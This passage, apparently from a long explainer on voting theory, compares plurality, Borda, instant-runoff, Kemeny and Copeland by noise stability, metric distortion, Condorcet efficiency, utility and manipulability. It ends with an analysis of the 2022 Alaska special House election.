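Heilman also asked which rule is most stable if it must always elect a Condorcet winner, a condition Borda violates. He had no guess at the answer.

With three candidates, the Condorcet condition fixes the result in about 91.2% of large random elections. In the space of margins, each candidate is the Condorcet winner in a wedge with an angle of about 109.5 degrees. The rest of the space consists of two cones, one for each direction of the majority cycle. Rules that meet the condition can differ only in how they divide these cones, so none of them can use the three 120-degree sectors that are best without the condition. The plurality limit is still an upper bound, but it doesn't show which of these rules is best. Proving that would require solving a different geometric problem, in which most of the division is fixed in advance.

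For three candidates and very rare errors, comparing border lengths suggests that overruling the narrowest majority is the most stable rule. This rule divides each cone along the shortest border that separates the three neighbouring wedges. Giving a whole cone to one candidate, for example, produces a longer border. But the shortest border might not give the most stable rule at a fixed error rate such as 10%, and the argument does not cover four or more candidates.

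### Errors that swap neighbours

Replacing a whole ballot with a random one is a severe error. A voter who is unsure about two similar candidates is more likely to put them in the wrong order and leave the rest alone. Heilman notes that swapping two randomly chosen candidates leads to an equivalent conjecture with an adjusted error rate. The equivalence does not extend to errors that swap only candidates ranked next to each other, since scoring rules are then no longer equally stable.

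Suppose voters rank three candidates at random, and a random pair of neighbouring candidates is then swapped on a share q of the ballots. Every swap transfers one point under Borda, while plurality totals change only when the top two candidates are swapped, which transfers a whole vote. The correlation between the totals before and after is 1 − 3q/4 for plurality and 1 − q/2 for Borda. If 2% of ballots contain a swap, the winner changes about 8.2% of the time under plurality and 6.7% under Borda. With ten candidates, a swap disturbs the plurality total about ten times as much as the Borda total, relative to each total's usual size, and rare swaps change the plurality winner about three times as often as the Borda winner.

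A worst-case measure leads to the opposite conclusion. In *On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments*, Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka (2007) asked how likely the winner is to stay the same after one random swap of neighbours in the least favourable profile. They had in mind software agents or robots that send their rankings over unreliable connections. If a ranking is stored as one bit for each pair of candidates, flipping the bit for two neighbours gives another valid ranking, but flipping any other bit creates a cycle, which the receiver can detect.

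For ten candidates and a number of voters divisible by ten, their bounds are:

| Rule | Chance of surviving one swap in the worst profile |
|---|---|
| Plurality | at least 89% |
| Veto (one point to everyone except the last) | at least 89% |
| Bucklin | at least 89% |
| Plurality with a runoff between the top two | at least 83% |
| Copeland, Minimax | at most 11% |
| Borda | at most 10% |

Bucklin counts first places, then adds second places, and so on until some candidate appears on a majority of ballots.

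In the worst profile for Borda, each ranking is the previous one rotated by one place, so all candidates tie and almost any swap that helps a rival changes the winner. Plurality also produces a tie in this profile, but only one in nine possible swaps affects a first place. The measure therefore reflects how many swaps matter when candidates are tied, but not how often they tie or how quickly a real lead disappears. Procaccia and colleagues suggested an average-case analysis as the next step.

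Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Winners*, did such an analysis on 800 artificial elections, each with 10 candidates and 100 voters. Some had uniformly random ballots. In others, voters clustered around a common ranking, copied one another, or ranked candidates by distance in a space of opinions. For each election, they applied increasing numbers of random swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots, drew 500 altered elections at each level, and recorded the level at which the original winner's chance of winning fell below 50%.

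Borda winners usually survived more swaps than plurality winners. For Borda, the most common threshold by far was 45% of all possible swaps, while plurality's thresholds were spread more evenly, with small peaks at 10% and 45%. Boehmer and colleagues explain that under plurality, a losing candidate with many second places can gain first places after a few swaps, and the winner has the most first places to lose. In one election, the candidate who was seventh under plurality became the most likely winner after about 10% of the possible swaps, because many voters had ranked that candidate near the top.

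In *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022) compared five voting rules under errors that follow the Mallows model. They again used 10 candidates and 100 voters, with 500 elections at each of 16 levels of agreement among voters. Copeland and Borda were the most robust, followed by Bucklin, instant-runoff and plurality. When the original ballots were uniformly random, the original winner's chance of still winning fell below 50% at an average of about 4.5 swaps per ballot under plurality and instant-runoff, and about 9 under the other three.

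Copeland ranks last in Heilman's simulations but joint first in the study by Boehmer and colleagues. The two studies differ in the errors, the number of candidates and the treatment of ties. Boehmer and colleagues count the original Copeland winner as surviving if that candidate is still among the tied winners, so a lottery to break the tie cannot remove them.

### Voters who are not random

In his 2021 survey, Heilman called his assumptions about voters unrealistic. When voters have structured opinions, the kind of error can matter even if the leading candidate is well ahead.

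In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied whether a voting rule gives the same result on predicted rankings as on people's true rankings, which can take any form. Their system, built for a food charity, learns to predict how donors, volunteers and recipients would rank the organisations that could receive each donation, and applies a voting rule to the predictions. About 90% of the predicted pairwise comparisons are correct.

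They proved that if errors follow the Mallows model and two candidates' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance that Borda reverses them shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. They also constructed a profile with clear margins in which Kemeny, ranked pairs, Copeland and every other rule that follows consistent majorities are likely to reverse a pair.

For example, suppose 55 voters rank x directly above y, and 45 rank y far above x. If errors reverse neighbours 20% of the time but hardly ever reverse distant candidates, about 11 of the 55 votes for x switch, and y leads by 56 to 44. More voters would not help, because the errors consistently favour y. Maskin treats a wide gap between two candidates as evidence of strong preference, but here it makes a vote harder to reverse by accident. The stability result favours Borda partly because it measures a clear lead in Borda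 points. In this example x has a ten-vote majority, but Borda ranks y higher even before any errors occur.

Boehmer and colleagues also tested real results under the rules in use. They treated each Formula 1 race from 1981 to 2018 as a ballot that ranks the drivers. In 2007, an average of five random swaps across the season gave a 22% chance that the champion would lose the title. The champion won by one point, and a single swap could shift a driver's score by two points.

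The political results were more robust. For 1,317 Polish city councils elected in 2014, each district counted as a voter that ranked the parties by their local results. The party with the most seats usually kept its lead until the noise made the rankings almost random, and only seven cities had very fragile results. Ten of the twelve British general elections from 1974 to 2019 were more robust still. The main exception was February 1974, when Labour won 301 seats and the Conservatives 297. With an average of about 13 swaps among the 635 constituencies, Labour had an 11.7% chance of losing its lead.

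These tests measure how robust results are, not how voting rules differ. In many ranked elections, the choice of rule does not change the winner. In the 538 US elections that Todd and Volić examined, instant-runoff failed only twice to elect the Condorcet winner when there was one.

The winner of a Borda count can depend on how it scores candidates whom a voter leaves unranked. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) compares five ways of scoring them. All five elected the same candidate in 384 of 421 elections, but one elected the Condorcet loser in some two-candidate elections.

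This can happen if a candidate ranked second earns 1 point but a candidate left off the ballot earns none. Suppose 60 voters give A 2 points and B 1, while 40 list only B and give B 2. B wins 140 to 120, although 60% of the voters prefer A. The argument that singles out Borda from the other scoring rules therefore works only if voters rank every candidate, or if incomplete rankings are handled in a way that preserves the link with head-to-head votes.

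### A stable result can be a bad one

Noise stability does not measure whether the original winner was a good choice. B's victory under Borda in the profile with 60 and 40 voters is very stable, but a supporter of majority rule still considers it a mistake.

In some of their artificial electorates, Boehmer and colleagues found reasons to prefer the less stable rule. Suppose slightly more than half the voters rank ten candidates the same way and the rest rank them in reverse. Every rule in the comparison elects the majority's favourite. Under instant-runoff, the two groups' favourites usually remain the last two candidates after a few swaps of neighbouring candidates. Reversing their order on a ballot takes nine such swaps, so the winner is hard to change. Under Copeland, the majority's second choice can overtake its first choice with one swap on each of a few ballots.

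Boehmer and colleagues argue that when a small difference in size between two opposed groups decides an election, the winner should not be too robust. On this view, the greater fragility of Borda, Bucklin and Copeland is an advantage.

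## Other numerical measures of a good voting rule

Different measures favour different voting rules. Some assess whether the winner is a good candidate, which could mean the objectively correct choice, one close to the voters, one who beats every rival head-to-head or one who gives voters the most total utility. Others measure how often a rule rewards voters for misstating their preferences or breaks conditions such as IIA.

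### Finding the correct answer

Condorcet treated voting partly as a way to discover the truth. Suppose one of two candidates is objectively better, and each voter independently recognises this with probability p above 1/2. By Condorcet's jury theorem, which Mossel restates, the majority's chance of being right increases with the number of voters, taken to be odd, and approaches 1. At p = 0.55, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 voters about 99.9%.

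For three or more candidates, Condorcet assumed that the candidates have a true order. Each voter compares every pair of candidates, gets each comparison right with probability p > 1/2, and starts again if the answers form a cycle. This is the Mallows model with φ = (1 − p)/p. Voters err independently, so the probability of a whole profile is proportional to φ raised to the total number of pairwise disagreements with the true order. Since φ is below 1, the order most likely to have produced the ballots is the one with the fewest disagreements, which is Kemeny's ranking. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, credit Young's 1988 work with this justification of Kemeny's rule.

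In the earlier cycle with groups of 40, 35 and 25 voters, the ranking A, B, C has ten fewer disagreements with the ballots than B, C, A. If voters are right 60% of the time, A, B, C is (3/2)¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely as B, C, A to have produced the ballots. At 51% it is only 1.5 times as likely, but Kemeny's ranking is the same for any accuracy above 50%.

The most likely order need not start with the candidate most likely to be best. A candidate's probability of being best is the sum of the probabilities of all the orders that the candidate heads. In this example, the two orders headed by A have 120 and 170 disagreements, and those headed by B have 130 and 150. If all six orders are equally likely beforehand, A is more likely than B to be best when p is above about 50.5%, and B is more likely when p is lower. When ballots are nearly random, the candidate most likely to be best is the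 one whose orders have the fewest disagreements on average, which is the Borda winner.

Other rules are the most accurate under other models of voter error. Plurality is the most accurate if each voter is more likely to rank the best candidate first than any other candidate, and the rest of the ballot is uninformative. Borda is the most accurate if the best candidate's chance of taking each place on a ballot falls by a constant factor from one place to the next.

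Caragiannis and colleagues also ask how many ballots a rule needs to recover the whole true order reliably. Under Condorcet's model, no rule needs fewer than Kemeny's. For every rule that returns a consistent majority ranking whenever one exists, the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, while for plurality it grows exponentially. With ten candidates and φ = 1/2, only 1 ballot in 1,023 puts the worst candidate first and 2 in 1,023 put the next worst first, so plurality needs thousands of ballots to order those two reliably. Finding only the winner is much easier, and plurality is close to the best rule for that in a different error model.

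All these results assume that a correct answer exists and that voters err independently. These assumptions are plausible for volunteers who label images, but voters in a political election often disagree because they want different things. If they share misinformation, adding voters does not correct the resulting errors.

### Metric distortion

In the metric distortion model, voters and candidates are points in a space, and a candidate suits a voter less the further apart they are. Voters rank the candidates from nearest to furthest. A voting rule uses only these rankings, so it cannot always find the candidate with the lowest average distance from the voters. The rule's distortion is the highest possible ratio of the winner's average distance to that candidate's, over all elections and all distances consistent with the ballots. Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl introduced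 the measure in 2015.

Suppose A and B are 2 units apart, with half the voters midway between them and half at B. The midway voters are indifferent, so they may all rank A first, which produces a tie. If the rule elects A, the average distance is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, which is 3 times the average of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for B. The ballots would be the same if the voters who rank A first stood at A and those who rank B first stood midway, and then a rule that elects B would do equally badly. No rule without a lottery can therefore guarantee a ratio below 3. A coin toss gives an average distance of 1 and a ratio of 2, and no lottery can guarantee a lower ratio.

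A Condorcet winner w never has a ratio above 3. Let D be the distance from w to the best candidate, o. At least half the voters prefer w to o, and each of them is at least D/2 from o, so the average distance to o is at least D/4. These voters are no farther from w than from o, and the others are at most D farther, so the average distance to w exceeds the average distance to o by at most D/2. Since D/2 is at most twice the average distance to o, the average distance to w is at most three times the average distance to o.

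The bounds for several rules with m candidates are:

| Rule | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 2m − 1 |
| Borda | 2m − 1 |
| Instant-runoff | Grows at least as fast as √(log m) and at most as fast as log m |
| Copeland | 5 |
| Plurality Matching and Plurality Veto | 3 |

Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021) list the first four in *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting* and prove that instant-runoff's distortion stays below a fixed number if all voters and candidates lie on a line.

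With ten candidates, the bound is 19 for both plurality and Borda, but for opposite reasons. In both worst cases, one tenth of the voters are midway between W and B, and the rest are at B. Under plurality, the other eight candidates are also at B, where they split the vote and let W tie for first place. Under Borda, they are next to W. Each midway voter can then rank W first and B last, giving W a lead of nine points over B, while each voter at B ranks W second and gives B a lead of only one. The Borda case is an extreme version of the 45–55 profile, in which a party gains by nominating a second candidate.

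*Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) shows that Borda does much better if voters rank candidates with some randomness instead of always by exact distance. Extra candidates then do much less to raise a bad candidate's score.

In 2020 Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found the first rule with distortion 3, Plurality Matching. Kizilkaya and Kempe later found a simpler one, Plurality Veto. Each candidate starts with one point for each voter who ranks them first. Voters then take turns removing a point from their least favourite of the candidates who still have points, and the candidate whose point is removed last wins. In the earlier 100-voter election, where A, B and C each win under some rule, C wins whatever order the voters go in.

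The proof is short. Suppose voter v removes a point that came from voter u. The winner w still has points at that time, so v likes w at least as much as u's favourite. The distance from v to u's favourite is at most the distance from v to o, plus the distance from o to u, plus the distance from u to u's favourite. The last of these is no more than the distance from u to o. Therefore

d(v, w) ≤ d(v, o) + 2d(u, o).

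Each voter gives one point and removes one, so averaging over all voters gives a ratio of at most 3. But Plurality Veto cannot elect a candidate with no first-place votes, even a Condorcet winner, and its result can depend on the order in which voters remove points.

Voting rules that use lotteries can do better. Their best distortion guarantee was 2.753 in 2024. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) improved the guarantee to 2.1248, just above the known lower limit of 2.11264. The main ideas of its analysis came from the language models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

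The method starts from a game in which one player draws two candidates from a lottery, the other names a challenger, and a random voter picks a favourite among the three. If the lottery is the first player's best strategy, choosing the winner by that lottery gives a distortion of at most 7/3. The rule with the 2.1248 bound replaces the two draws with a more general way of scoring the challenger.

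Such lotteries may give many candidates a chance of winning. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, prove that a lottery over two candidates is always enough to get below 3, though their guaranteed improvement is extremely small. No two-candidate lottery can guarantee less than 7/3.

The model's main assumption is that distances can be added across voters, which requires the same kind of comparison between people as score voting. Cai and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the guarantee holds for every possible space, so nobody has to know the distances. However, a worst-case ratio does not measure how well a rule usually performs.

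### Condorcet winners and total utility

Condorcet efficiency is how often a rule elects the Condorcet winner when one exists. Condorcet methods score 100% by definition. Under impartial culture, with three candidates and a large electorate, instant-runoff scores about 96%, Borda 90% and plurality 76%. With three candidates, instant-runoff fails to elect a Condorcet winner only when it eliminates that candidate first, because a Condorcet winner who reaches the final round always wins it.

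Borda can be the best rule when the measure is total utility instead. If each voter's utilities for the three candidates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, as in the earlier example of Maskin's model, a candidate's expected total utility rises in proportion to their Borda points, so no other rule for ranked ballots can do better on average.

One measure of a voting rule is the share of the possible gain in total utility it achieves, where 0% means choosing a candidate at random and 100% means always choosing the candidate with the highest total utility. In a large electorate, plurality achieves 75%, instant-runoff 81%, Kemeny's rule 84% and Borda 87%. Even Borda falls short of 100% because rankings don't show how much more a voter prefers one candidate to another.

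The result depends on how utilities arise. If a voter's utility falls with distance from the winner on a political scale, Condorcet methods can do as well as Borda. Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and candidates A, B and C stand at 20, 50 and 81. A is the first choice of 35% of voters, C of 34.5% and B of 30.5%. Plurality and instant-runoff elect A, whose average distance from the voters is 34. Borda and every Condorcet method elect B, whose average distance is 25.

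*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) makes an earlier model more realistic by using data from the Cooperative Election Study, a US survey. The differences between instant-runoff and Condorcet methods largely disappear in the adapted model. According to the paper, the strong performance of Condorcet methods in theoretical models may not carry over to real elections, where candidates and parties would respond to the new rule.

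### How often false ballots pay

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that some voter can gain from a false ballot in some profile. Quantitative versions estimate how common such profiles are. Mossel and Miklós Rácz prove the most general one. If a rule differs from every non-manipulable rule on at least a share ε of profiles, and ballots are random, the chance that some voter can gain from a false ballot is at least a fixed power of ε divided by fixed powers of the numbers of voters and candidates. Mossel concludes that manipulation is "easy on average".

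That phrase contrasts with rules that are computationally hard to manipulate. It does not mean that a typical voter in a large election can change the winner. A single false ballot can matter only when the vote is tied or almost tied. Under plurality with three candidates and n voters, random ballots produce a tie for first place with probability about 0.73/√n, which is 0.7% for 10,000 voters and 0.07% for a million.

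Large groups have more power. Suppose x wins an election with three candidates and random ballots, and then every voter who prefers y to x moves y to first place, a strategy called compromising. About half the voters prefer y to x, so under plurality y gets about half the first places and x gets about a third. Under Borda, y averages 7/6 points per ballot and x averages 1. The strategy therefore almost always elects y under both rules.

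Under instant-runoff, compromising works only if a majority prefers y to x, so x was not a Condorcet winner. That happens in about 12% of these elections. Under Kemeny's rule, compromising works only when there is a cycle, which happens in about 9%.

Kemeny's rule is vulnerable to another strategy, burying, in which y's supporters also put x last. Then z beats x and y beats z, each by about two to one, while x still narrowly beats y. Kemeny's rule overrules the narrow majority and elects y. Burying x has no such effect under instant-runoff, because a ballot's lower places do not count while its first choice is still in the race. Supporters of y can try to get x eliminated early by ranking z first, but too many such votes would also harm y.

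These calculations overstate how easy manipulation is, because they assume evenly matched candidates, perfect cooperation and no response from x's supporters. Simulations with other models of voters support part of the comparison. James Green-Armytage and colleagues found that instant-runoff is much less vulnerable to compromising than plurality or Borda (cited in Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023, *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*).

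### Grading IIA and unanimity

*Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) gives a voting rule two scores between 0 and 1 for each profile, one for IIA and one for unanimity, instead of testing whether the rule ever violates either axiom.

To grade IIA, they remove each of the m candidates in turn and recount the ballots. They then count the pairs of remaining candidates whose order has changed and add up these changes. The grade is

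1 − (total changes) / (m(m − 1)(m − 2)/2),

where the denominator is the largest possible number of changes. This measures the effect of withdrawals, which is not quite the same as Arrow's IIA.

The unanimity grade depends on the pair of candidates whose order in the group ranking has the least support. If a share M of the voters agrees with that order, the grade is M/(1 − M), or 1 if M is at least one half. A grade of 0 means that the rule has reversed a unanimous preference. To get a grade of 1, the rule must follow every majority, which is much more than the Pareto condition requires.

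In the 2022 council election in Renfrewshire Ward 2, which had five candidates, the grades were:

| Rule | IIA | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Plurality | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The single transferable vote is the version of instant-runoff for electing several winners. All three rules put Cathy McEwan first, so their grades differ only because of the lower places. Borda's IIA grade is based on 2 changes out of a possible 30, compared with 8 for the single transferable vote. A unanimity grade of 0.44 means that only about 31% of voters agreed with the order of some pair of candidates.

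Sana and colleagues tested five rules, none of them a Condorcet method, on 1,070 Scottish elections, and Borda most often had the highest grades. If majority comparisons produce a ranking without ties, a rule that returns this ranking scores 1 on both measures, because removing a candidate does not affect the other comparisons. Borda's success therefore shows that it often comes close to the majority ranking, but not that it is the best rule by these measures. Sana and colleagues add that political elections have other aims, such as representing sizeable minorities, which a majority ranking can fail to do.

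If one loser withdraws from a three-candidate election, majority rule decides between the other two, so the original winner is safe from either loser's withdrawal only if they are a Condorcet winner. Under impartial culture, some loser's withdrawal would change the result in about 31% of plurality elections, 18% of Borda elections, 12% of instant-runoff elections and 9% of elections under Kemeny's rule.

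### Failures in recorded elections

Failures are much rarer in real instant-runoff elections than random ballots suggest. Graham-Squire and McCune examined 182 US elections in which no candidate had a first-round majority. They found:

| Failure | Elections |
|---|---|
| The Condorcet winner lost | 2 |
| Removing one or more losers would change the winner | 3 |
| Extra support would make the winner lose | 3 |
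| Less support would make a loser win | 2 |
| Some voters would have done better by ranking fewer candidates or staying at home | 1 |
| Some voters would have done better by compromising | 7 |
| The winner's final total was not a majority of all ballots | 95 |

Only eight elections had any failure other than the one in the last row. The rates would be even lower if the data included elections with a first-round majority, where these failures cannot occur. But the computer search may have missed some cases, because no known test detects every paradox when ballots are incomplete.

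The 95 cases in the last row arise because ballots drop out of the count when all the candidates ranked on them have been eliminated. Some cities limit how many candidates a voter may rank. In 57 of the 72 elections where such a limit kept voters from ranking every candidate, the winner lacked a majority of all ballots, compared with 38 of the other 110. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) examined 110 contests in New York, Alaska and Portland and found that ballots dropping out changed the winner in only three.

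The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy compared more rules on about 4,000 recorded elections, roughly half of them political. In its *Empirical Analysis of Ranked Choice Voting Methods*, instant-runoff and Condorcet methods perform best and agree in the vast majority of elections. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* finds that extra support can hurt a candidate under instant-runoff but not under Borda variants, though Borda variants more often reward voters who compromise or leave candidates unranked.

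Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022 shows how several failures can occur together. It was the state's first election under instant-runoff, and followed the death of the longtime congressman Don Young. The candidates were the Democrat Mary Peltola and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, reconstructed the ballots, leaving out write-in candidates:

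| First choice | Second choice | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Begich | Palin | 27,053 |
| Begich | Peltola | 15,467 |
| Begich | None | 11,290 |
| Palin | Begich | 34,049 |
| Palin | Peltola | 3,652 |
| Palin | None | 21,272 |
| Peltola | Begich | 47,407 |
| Peltola | Palin | 4,645 |
| Peltola | None | 23,747 |

Peltola had 75,799 first-place votes, Palin 58,973 and Begich 53,810. Begich was eliminated, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. Yet Begich was the Condorcet winner, preferred to Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and to Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. The official count never used the second choices of Palin's and Peltola's supporters, many of whom had ranked Begich second. The Borda count would have elected Begich, with 189,076 points to Peltola's 170,717 and Palin's 149,644.

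Palin was the Condorcet loser and also a spoiler, because Begich would have won if she had withdrawn. Her supporters could have elected Begich, whom many of them preferred to Peltola, in two ways:

- **Compromising:** if 2,582 of those who ranked Begich second had put him first, Palin would have been eliminated instead.
- **Staying at home:** if 6,000 of the same group had not voted, Palin would again have been eliminated, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 81,859 to 79,451.

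Extra support could also have made Peltola lose the election. If 6,000 voters who listed only Palin had ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated. Peltola would then have lost to Begich by 87,859 to 85,451.

These failures may still be hard for voters to exploit. The same three candidates ran again in November, with a fourth who received less than 2% of the vote. Palin's supporters now had the August result as a guide, but she still finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich. Peltola won, and this time she was the Condorcet winner.

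### Where the measures conflict

In Alaska, the choice was between the candidate with the most first-place votes and the one who beat both rivals head-to-head. The numerical measures differ more widely in how they rank voting rules. Borda does best on total utility but shares the worst distortion bound with plurality. The two are equally stable when random errors replace whole ballots. Kemeny's rule is the most accurate under Condorcet's error model but is vulnerable to burying, which does not work under instant-runoff. In the table, percentages are for three candidates and a large electorate with random ballots, and the utility figures assume independent, uniform utilities.

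| Measure | Plurality | Instant-runoff | Borda | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate under Condorcet's error model | No | No | Only for naming the best candidate when ballots are almost random | Yes, for the full order |
| Worst-case distortion, m candidates | 2m − 1 | Grows slowly with m | 2m − 1 | At most 3 if there is a Condorcet winner |
| Condorcet efficiency | 76% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
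| Share of possible utility gain | 75% | 81% | 87% | 84% |
| Compromising by a large group works | Almost always | 12% | Almost always | 9% |
| Burying by a large group works | No effect | No effect | Almost always | Almost always |
| A loser's withdrawal could change the winner | 31% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
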